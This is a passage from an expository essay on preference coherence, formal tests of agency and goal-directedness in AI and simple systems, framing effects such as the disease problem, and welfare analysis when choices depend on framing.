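Compression is one way to make this trade-off. Suppose a diner always chooses the same way between any two of ten toppings. There are 45 pairs, so recording each choice separately takes 45 bits, while a ranking of the ten toppings takes only about 22. Now suppose the choices fit a ranking except that the diner picks their fifth favourite over their favourite, which creates a cycle. Recording the number of exceptions takes about 6 bits and identifying the pair takes about 6 more, so the ranking plus the exception takes about 34 bits. This is still fewer than 45, so the ranking is a real pattern and the odd choice is a departure from it.

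We could remove the cycle by including the menu in each outcome, but then any choices would fit, so specifying the diner's actual choices would take 45 bits again and save nothing. This gives us a reason to prefer the coarser outcomes without relying on what the diner ought to want. A saving of 11 bits is small enough to depend on the choice of description language, but with 100 toppings a ranking takes 525 bits and the full record takes 4,950.

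The original pizza cycle, by contrast, has only three toppings, so the full record takes just 3 bits, fewer than a ranking plus an exception. The diner's choices therefore reveal no goal about toppings that the cycle could violate. But if the diner also compares prices, works for wages and counts their change, wanting money explains much of what they do, and paying $3 to end up with the same pizza departs from that pattern.

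A system's choices can also form cycles without departing from any goal. Suppose a machine arranges nine toppings in a circle and, when offered two, picks the one from which the shorter route to the other runs clockwise. This short rule predicts every choice, but no ranking can, because the choices form cycles. From the design stance, the machine is working as designed. Its cycles aren't mistakes unless we find a goal elsewhere in its behaviour, as we did with the diner's money.

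On Lewis's view, we should start by assuming the diner wants ordinary things such as food and money, and treat one costly cycle as a mistake. If the diner kept paying for the same cycle while being careful with money everywhere else, that would be evidence that they wanted the swaps themselves.

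## Formal tests for agents and their dependence on a chosen description

Dennett held that a system has goals if we can predict it well by assuming that it has them, but he gave no formula for how accurate the predictions must be. Researchers have since proposed several, but the four main proposals all require the analyst to choose a set of variables first. An analyst could use a test without this requirement to determine whether a system has goals, and perhaps which outcomes to use when judging its coherence.

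### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's recorded inputs and outputs. A device reacts to its inputs by a rule. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, apart from some errors. Let M_d be the average probability that the possible devices give to the record, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, and let M_g be the same for agents. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

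P(agent | record) = M_g ÷ (M_d + M_g).

The analyst must first decide what the system senses and does, how its surroundings work, which rules and goals to consider, and how plausible each is.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle picks each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, and the agent explanation is that it wants to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more likely. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times more likely. A triangle that moved at random fitted neither explanation well, but the formula allows no third option, so it gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

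Another triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation was ahead by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals, the agent explanation was ahead by about 700 trillion to one for the same path.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo also just reacts to its input, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's parameters.

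How much shorter the agent explanation can be depends on how we penalize complexity. If we penalize only a program's length, we can turn any agent into a device by adding a planning program of fixed length, so the agent explanation is shorter by at most a fixed amount. If we also penalize slow programs, almost everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

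### Would the system adapt?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so a test that considers only behaviour might count it as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

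In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left.

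To apply the test, the analyst lists the variables and gives each one a mechanism, which is another variable that determines how the first depends on the rest. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing, and the cheese's mechanism is the odds of its being on the right. An experimenter then draws an arrow from W to V if changing W changes V while all the other variables, Y, stay fixed:

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)),

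where "do" means that the experimenter sets the variable. There is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. Further experiments separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change.

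A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning count as agents only if we include their training.

The choice of variables also determines what counts as a decision or a goal. Suppose an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the goal if we leave out the readings instead.

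*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that nothing in the method determines which variables are mechanisms. We can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method identifies an agent only if we include them.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The analyst chooses the decisions to explain and some target variables that the system's utility might depend on, and must be able to run other policies in the same environment. For each utility function over the targets and each level of success, the method finds the most random policy that achieves that level on average. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement that the best of these policies,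 q, offers over guessing at random:

MEG(π) = max over q of E_π[Σ (log q(action | observation) − log(1/n))].

Here π is the system's actual policy, E_π is the average over the behavior it produces, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. A mouse that can see which of two squares holds the cheese and always goes there scores log 2, or 0.69. One that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

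We can apply the formula to a thermostat. Suppose a room starts at 19°C or 21°C with equal probability, and the thermostat must raise or lower the temperature by one degree. Its score depends on which target we choose:

| Thermostat | Exact temperature | Whether it is 20°C | Whether it is from 18°C to 22°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves to 20°C | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves to 20°C 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
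| Always heats | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the target is the exact temperature, a thermostat stuck on heating gets the top score, because it maximizes a utility function that favours warmth. Even a thermostat that always moves the temperature away from 20°C gets 0.69, under a utility function that is lowest at 20°C. If the target is whether the room is at 20°C, the stuck thermostat succeeds half the time, no better than chance. If the target is whether the room is between 18°C and 22°C, nothing the thermostat does affects it, so every thermostat scores 0.

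MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem implying that adding detail to a target can never lower the goal-directedness score. This matches the earlier result that choices stay coherent when we describe outcomes more finely. It also means we can't find the right variables by looking for the highest score. If the target includes everything the system observes and does, Shah's construction gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence from the chosen variables, since the system may be pursuing something nobody measured.

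They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent must reach a goal square while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. Measured against the grid's own reward, a policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4, and one that moved at random 50% of the time scored 0.2. The scores rose to 26.1 and 2.9 when a computer searched for the utility function over positions that best predicted each policy.

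Widening the goal from one square to four lowered the optimal policy's score for the actual reward from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. The search still gave scores of 32 to 35, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behavior better than the actual one did. With a single goal square, the search gave 34.3 and missed the actual reward, which scored 37.8. When the method has to search, it guarantees only a lower bound.

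### Why optimality alone isn't enough

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, fix even less in advance. The analyst specifies only what the system can sense and do, and knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. The analyst may then attribute any beliefs and goal to it by imagining an environment, ε, that sometimes produces a success signal the system can't see. The system's policy π is optimal for ε if, for every other policy π′,

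P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, ε).

The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes. Every system is optimal for some environment, such as one in which success is impossible.

One possible test for agency is whether a policy is the only optimal one for some environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy passes if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. This resembles Shah's construction, but relies partly on a strange belief about the environment. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because if it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. The working thermostat and the one stuck on heating are both deterministic,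 so both pass.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, action A will bring another success, but if it fails, only action B will bring one. The system can't tell which has happened. If it wants at least one success, it should choose B, since A brings a success only if the system already has one. We can therefore interpret the system as certain that its first step failed, even though that step probably succeeded.

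McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to tests like Orseau's. It defeats any test that checks only whether some goal fits, but Orseau and colleagues also weigh how plausible each goal was beforehand, and they would give very little initial weight to a goal that prescribes every move. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank interpretations, though they consider ranking a crucial part of Dennett's idea. They suspect the solution involves limits on what a system can compute or remember.

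### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a definition of agency with four parts, each of which requires a commitment from the observer:

| Property | What it means | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
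| Source of action | Its actions originate within it | Which causal variables to include |
| Goal-directedness | It has goals that regulate what it does | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal |
| Adaptivity | It adjusts its actions to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

Together, the four choices make up a reference frame. If someone is feeling their way with a stick, we can draw the agent's boundary at the hand or at the end of the stick. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton's results. For goals, they point out that any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero, so we need some further principle to exclude trivial goals. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense, but in another it is a fixed rule.

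They call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. They show that different plausible frames can lead to different verdicts, but one frame may still be better than another. They themselves suggest that we could choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but they leave open which principles are defensible.

In some cases the evidence does favour one frame. Letting agents change goals made the turning triangle's path far more probable. If an agent keeps a single goal for t steps, allowing for changes lowers the probability of its path by only a factor of about t + 1 at most. Someone who insists on fixed goals and calls the triangle a device is therefore using a worse model of the same data.

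In other cases, two frames answer different questions. A thermostat considered alone doesn't adapt to a rewired heater, but the system made up of the thermostat and its designers does. Both statements are true, but we need the first to repair this thermostat and the second to predict next year's model.

Even after we choose a description of a system, we can misidentify its agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their rewards. A plausible model treats only the critic as an agent, which implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Their experiments would correct this model by showing that the actor adapts too. The corrected model is accurate, and so is a coarser one in which the actor and critic form a single agent that seeks reward.

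Kenton and colleagues also offer rules for choosing variables. We should be able to measure and change each variable, and no value of one should rule out a value of another. The second rule prevents an analyst from using the menu as one variable and also including it in the outcome labels of another, because "home when the alternative is Rome" can't occur when the alternative is mountaineering. But the analyst could comply by dropping the separate menu variable, so the rules narrow the choice of variables but don't fully determine it.

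### An alternative based on information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so it could no longer be an objective feature of anything.

This doesn't follow. The thermostat's scores of 0.69 for one target and 0 for another are both facts about the thermostat, and anyone who calculates them will get the same numbers. Frame-dependence only rules out verdicts that don't specify the variables.

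Kagan and colleagues propose classifying a system by how it processes information internally. Let I(t) be the system's input at time t, R(t) its response and ε(t) random noise.

- **Class I** systems have no memory and only scale their input: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where α(t) doesn't depend on the input.
- **Class II** systems can remember past inputs and transform them, but the transformation T is fixed: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
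- **Class III** systems change the transformation itself as a result of their own activity.

The proposal allows only Class III systems to be agents, although belonging to the class isn't enough. It has the advantage of distinguishing systems that behave alike but work differently.

It still needs a frame. It puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but engineers use both names for a thermostat that switches fully on or fully off. The boundary between Classes II and III also depends on the description. Suppose a thermostat learns its owner's preferred temperature from past corrections. If the preferred temperature is part of its rule, the rule changes and the thermostat belongs in Class III. If the temperature is part of its memory, a fixed rule updates that memory and the thermostat belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues say we must make this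 choice about adaptivity.

### From grid worlds to trained models

Orseau's and MacDermott's experiments all use small grids. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to neural networks by using a network's internal states as targets, which would provide evidence beyond the network's behaviour.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, extend Kenton's definition to language models, but they don't measure anything. They grade systems by how each one generates actions, represents their results, and adapts. A thermostat reacts to its input without adapting, while a language model adapts to its context even though its parameters stay fixed during a conversation.

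On Kenton's account, a trained policy with fixed parameters generally isn't an agent. But people count as agents partly because we can tell them when the effects of their actions have changed, and we can tell a language model this too. If a model learns from its prompt that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stops using it, the model has adapted in one sense. Whether it passes Kenton's test depends on whether we treat the prompt as an input to a fixed policy or as part of what determines the policy.

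## When choices change with the description of the options

So far, the analyst has chosen how to describe outcomes. But agents also describe outcomes to themselves, and people often choose differently when only the description changes. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A frame is a feature of a choice's presentation that leaves the options unchanged.

### An assumption without an axiom

Description invariance requires that an agent's preferences stay the same when only the description of the options changes. It seems at least as basic as transitivity, yet it isn't one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Tversky and Kahneman explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that theorists assume it tacitly when they specify the options. The axioms apply to a set of gambles, and each gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Two descriptions of one gamble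 give the same list, so the theory can't represent a preference for one over the other.

To state the requirement, we need a set of descriptions and a map φ that sends each description d to the option it describes. Invariance holds if the agent's choices fit a utility function of the form

U(d) = u(φ(d)).

This is the same rule as for coarse outcomes, with descriptions in place of detailed outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman call a standard form like φ(d) a canonical representation. Our visual system produces something similar when we see a white circle as white and round, even when we view it at an angle in dim light. Tversky and Kahneman find that people don't automatically form canonical representations when they make choices.

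Someone still has to decide which descriptions φ maps to the same option. Tversky and Kahneman leave this to the decision-maker, treating two descriptions as equivalent if that person would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programmes described by how many people they would save, and another chose between programmes described by how many would die.

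| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" wording (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: **72% chose this** | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that none will: **28%** |
| "Die" wording (155 people) | 400 people will die: **22%** | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will: **78%** |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, then 400 die, so both groups apparently faced the same choice. Each participant saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second, since 72 − 22 = 50.

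Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose saving x lives is worth √x and losing x lives is worth −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, while a 2/3 chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3. The sure programme therefore has the higher value under the first wording, and the gamble has the higher value under the second. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains.

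The effect has held up in much larger studies, though it is smaller than it first appeared. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples.

Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found a framing effect of d = 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the survey's data, reports that 66.2% of people chose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and 36.5% under the "die" wording. By the same reasoning as before, at least about 30% of people would have switched. The effect varied between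 countries. The share choosing the sure programme fell from 68% to 27% in Australia, but only from 54% to 35% in the Czech Republic.

### Exactly 200 or at least 200?

The two wordings describe the same programme only if people take the numbers as exact. In conversation, a number is often a minimum. Someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may well have $25. If people read the disease problem this way, the sure programme differs between the two wordings:

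| Reading | "200 people will be saved" | "400 people will die" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 200 survivors | 200 survivors |
| At least | 200 to 600 survivors | 0 to 200 survivors |

This ambiguity hardly affects the gamble, in which either everyone lives or everyone dies. The gamble saves 200 people on average. On the "at least" reading, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should choose the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second, as most people did.

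The psychologist David Mandel tested this in 2014. In his experiments, the framing effect vanished when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact, and returned when the wording included "at least". Most people who saw the standard wording said they had read the numbers as minimums. But in 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found strong framing effects after using instructions, examples and quizzes to make sure people understood that saving 200 meant losing 400. The "at least" reading probably explains some people's choices, but doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

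### What a speaker's wording gives away

Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, a listener may learn different things from them. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, call this information leakage. Speakers choose their words for a reason, so their choice of words is evidence about what they know or think. Suppose a speaker is more likely to use description A instead of B when some condition C holds:

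P(speaker uses A | C) > P(speaker uses A | not C).

By Bayes' rule, C is more likely after we hear A than after we hear B. If C matters to our decision, we may reasonably respond differently to the two descriptions.

In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had a die with the colours reversed. When black came up three times, 83% of the people with the mostly white die described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

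Suppose a listener thinks the two dice are equally likely. If the listener hears that black came up three times out of six, the probability that the die was mostly white is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker reports three white rolls instead, that probability is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The listener should therefore draw different conclusions from the two reports, even though they are logically equivalent.

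Sher and McKenzie also looked for leakage in the disease problem. They gave people a full description of each programme, with how many would live and how many would die, and asked which they preferred. Each person then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. Among people who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. "200 people will be saved" is therefore some evidence that the speaker recommends the programme.

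The evidence is fairly weak, however. A listener who first thought the speaker equally likely to prefer either programme should now be about 63% confident the speaker prefers the sure one. That hardly seems enough to explain a drop from 72% to 22%. Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary, partly because most speakers described the gamble by both lives saved and deaths, whereas the original problem uses one or the other throughout.

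The case for leakage is stronger when the description concerns a single proportion, such as a treatment's survival rate. A speaker who mentions the mortality rate may be hinting that it is unusually high. But leakage may not explain all of these effects either. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after seeing the results of each at three points. Of those shown survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, who presumably had less to learn from a hint about what was normal.

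Listeners can also stop relying on such hints. When Leong and McKenzie (2018) gave speakers and listeners conflicting interests, speakers stopped choosing their frames consistently, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. This supports the view of Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

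Sher and McKenzie keep description invariance, but they require people to make the same decision only when two descriptions give them the same relevant information. On this view, someone can treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as the same outcome and still respond to the wording, because it changes how likely they think various outcomes are.

### Agamemnon at Aulis

In the laboratory, people usually change their minds when someone points out that the two descriptions are equivalent. In *Frame It Again*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that such easy cases have distorted our understanding of framing. He defends people who know that two descriptions apply to the same thing and still prefer it under one of them. His later article *Rational framing effects* (2022) uses an example from the Greek playwright Aeschylus.

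Agamemnon is leading a fleet to Troy, but there is no wind. A prophet tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before the fleet can sail. Bermúdez describes his preferences like this:

following Artemis's will ≻ failing his ships and people ≻ murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Bermúdez agrees that ordinary cycles are irrational, because an agent with cyclical preferences prefers another option to whatever they choose. But he thinks we rank outcomes as we frame them, so Agamemnon is ranking three things and his preferences don't form a cycle.

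Bermúdez argues that this can be rational. Real decisions don't come with a complete list of options and reasons. People have to work these out, and each frame draws attention to different reasons. One frame highlights Agamemnon's duty as a commander, and another his duty as a father. Someone in a complicated situation ought to consider all the relevant reasons, which may require looking at it through several frames. Bermúdez concludes that if this process produces conflicting preferences, they are rational because the process is.

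It seems rational for Agamemnon to consider both frames, but that doesn't mean he should end up with both preferences. He can't follow Artemis's will without murdering his daughter, so he has only two options. Whichever he chooses, he prefers the other under some description. Bermúdez sees the same problem in ordinary cycles.

Some critics reply that these preferences aren't the best way to represent Agamemnon. If a preference is a judgement about which act is better overall, he may think only that the sacrifice is better in one respect and worse in another. If it is a disposition to act, he may be disposed to do different things depending on which description he is thinking of. Other critics think that a conflict between values leaves a person's preferences incomplete. Agamemnon would then resemble the person torn between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but with far more at stake.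 He would still need a way to weigh his duties against each other, which standard decision theory doesn't provide because it assumes complete preferences.

Bermúdez also applies his idea to self-control. Someone may prefer an extra hour in bed to the benefits of exercise, but prefer "having successfully resisted temptation" to the extra hour. He counts the benefits of exercise and having resisted temptation as one outcome under two descriptions. But a person could get the same benefits without feeling tempted, so the second description adds a fact. If we include both facts in the outcome, the person may simply prefer exercising.

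### One outcome or two?

Whether a framing effect is a mistake depends on whether the two descriptions describe the same outcome. If we treat the frame as part of the outcome, anyone who reverses their choice in the disease problem is coherent, just as every pattern of choice became coherent when we treated the menu as part of the outcome. To judge coherence, we therefore need a standard for when two outcomes are the same. We can compare the standards from earlier sections, assuming that the numbers are exact and that people learn nothing about the speaker's opinion from the wording.

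A test based on resources would describe the outcome by the number of survivors and the money left. Suppose an official starts with the gamble, pays $1 to swap it for the sure programme under the "saved" wording, then pays $1 to swap back under the "die" wording. The official ends up with the original programme and $2 less. Without such trades, the reversal wastes nothing, because both programmes save 200 people on average.

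In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people lose money without any trader to exploit them. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The popular pair is $10 worse whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair.

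A test based on reasons, such as Broome's requirement of indifference, would also rule out the reversal in the disease problem. Calling 200 people "saved" doesn't make the outcome better for them or for the 400 who die. The same test seems to count against Agamemnon's preferences. The sacrifice obeys a goddess and kills his daughter, and these are both important reasons, but they apply to the act however he describes it.

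Using natural variables leads to the same conclusion about the disease problem. Hospital records, death certificates and a later census would all show how many people survived, but not which wording the official had read. However, the official may remember the wording, and the documents the official read may preserve it. As with the diner's history of trades, naturalness alone doesn't exclude a detail that leaves several records. The wording also helps predict what the official will choose, so a good model of the official should include it, even if it isn't part of the outcome.

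The standards can give different results for other framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when told that it fully protected against one of two equally common virus strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases. The two strains cause identical symptoms, so someone who cares only about falling ill has no reason to prefer either version. Both versions leave people equally healthy on average, so a test based on resources would also treat them as equivalent. But knowing which strain the vaccine blocks helps predict who will fall ill and which virus will spread next. An analyst using natural variables could therefore count the two descriptions as different outcomes, and someone who paid extra for the first would pass the coherence test.

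## Judging welfare when choices depend on the frame

Employers and governments often want to give people what they prefer, even when people's choices depend on the frame. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study an American company where 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, but 86% stayed in when the company enrolled them automatically. Employees were free to join or not under either policy, so we can't infer from these figures alone what most of them wanted. Economists have proposed several ways to draw conclusions from such choices, and each requires someone to separate the options from the frame.

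### Choices with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write c(A, f) for the option a person chooses from menu A under frame f. A frame is something that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or the option that a website selects by default. When a matchmaker chooses a husband for a woman, the woman isn't a frame, because the same man married to a different woman is a different outcome.

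An observer who doesn't know the frame sees only the options that the person sometimes chooses from each menu:

C(A) = all x such that c(A, f) = x for some frame f.

Suppose the person follows some ranking in each frame, though the ranking may differ between frames. Suppose also that whenever they choose x from A in some frame and from B in some frame, they choose x from A and B combined in some frame. Salant and Rubinstein prove that C then looks like the choices of someone with a single transitive ranking, possibly with gaps. A stronger condition makes the ranking complete.

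A moody diner violates the condition. In a good mood, the diner ranks anchovy above mushroom and mushroom above pepperoni, and in a bad mood the order is reversed. The diner therefore sometimes chooses mushroom over anchovy and sometimes chooses it over pepperoni, but never chooses it when all three are available. No single ranking fits these choices. To allow mushroom in both pairs, a ranking must put neither of the others above it, but such a ranking would also allow mushroom from the full menu.

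Ignoring the frame can also hide a person's preferences. If a shopper multiplies each product's value by the number of advertisements for it, enough advertising can lead them to choose any product. An observer who ignores the advertisements would conclude that the shopper is indifferent between all products.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that relies only on choices that don't conflict. The analyst first decides which situations, each consisting of a menu and a frame, to admit as evidence. Then

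x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admitted situation.

They treat x as better for the person than y only if x P* y, and otherwise leave the two unranked.

P* can't contain a cycle if the analyst admits at least one situation for every finite menu and the person always chooses something. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x. From a menu of all three, the person can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But the person must choose one, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

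Suppose the diner picks mushroom over pepperoni, anchovy over mushroom, and pepperoni over anchovy, and picks anchovy when all three are available. Then anchovy P* mushroom and mushroom P* pepperoni, but anchovy and pepperoni are unranked, because the diner has chosen each of them when the other was available. P* isn't transitive here, but a planner who follows it from one option to the next can't end up back at the first.

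If the person follows a ranking in each frame and every menu can appear in every frame, x P* y means that x ranks above y in all the frames. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses between an apple, cake and crisps. With two frames, the criterion ranks two of the three pairs, and it ranks fewer as we admit more:

| Frame added | Customer's ranking in that frame | Pairs that P* still ranks |
|---|---|---|
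| All items equally prominent | apple ≻ cake ≻ crisps | All three |
| Cake at the front | cake ≻ apple ≻ crisps | Apple over crisps, cake over crisps |
| Crisps at the front | apple ≻ crisps ≻ cake | Apple over crisps |
| Crisps at the front, apples out of sight | crisps ≻ cake ≻ apple | None |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without ever placing something the person chose from a menu below something else on it. But P* may rank very few pairs for people whose choices vary a lot.

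### What belongs to the option

We could also remove the conflicts by treating "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" as different options. Bernheim and Rangel reject this as a general solution. As with menu labels, if we define the options by every feature of the situation, we can't learn anything from past choices.

To tell whether a feature belongs to the option or to the frame, they suggest asking what would change if a planner made the decision instead. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which a person chooses is part of the frame, because the person no longer chooses at that time once the planner decides. In one experiment, workers chose snacks for the following week, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. By this test, hunger when eating the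 snack is part of the outcome, and hunger when choosing it is part of the frame.

The test would also count Maurice's cowardice as part of the frame, since he doesn't turn down the mountains if someone else keeps him at home. The test therefore gives us a reason to exclude menus without first deciding which preferences are rational. But it doesn't seem to exclude the diner's history of trades, which stays the same whoever makes the next choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places, and their criterion works wherever they draw it.

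### Excluding misunderstood choices

P* can rank more pairs of options if the analyst counts choices from fewer situations. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding situations in which people misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic is coming from the right. We should infer their preferences from what they do when they notice the traffic, rather than conclude that they want to be hit by a car.

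Excluding a situation has much the same effect as changing the ontology. If we exclude every cafeteria frame except the first, the customer has one consistent ranking. The conflicts also disappear if we treat the same item in different positions as different items. In both cases, the analyst's decision about what to compare determines whether the customer looks inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel warn that "all behavior is coherent within a sufficiently narrow scope." They therefore want evidence from outside the choices, such as a test of what the person knew, or a brain scan showing that they couldn't process what they saw.

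Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't settle the question. Someone may plan in the morning to skip dessert, then order it in the evening. If we ask in the morning which decision to respect, the answer is another morning decision. It has no more authority than the original plan unless we have already decided to favor decisions made in the morning.

### Showing the sales tax

A supermarket experiment in *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) is a good case for excluding a frame. Most American shops leave sales tax off their shelf prices and add it at the register. For three weeks in 2006, a store in Northern California put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. The original tags stayed in place, and customers paid the same prices as before.

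Relative to other products and two similar stores, sales fell by 2.2 items a week in each product category, from a base of 29, or 7.6%. Chetty and colleagues estimate that raising prices by 1% reduces sales in these categories by 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have reduced them by about 11.7%. Shoppers who always took the tax into account wouldn't have responded to the tags at all, while shoppers who always ignored it would have cut their purchases by the full 11.7%. The estimated weight they normally give the tax is therefore

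1 − 7.6/(1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35,

meaning that they respond to a tax about a third as strongly as to an equal price rise.

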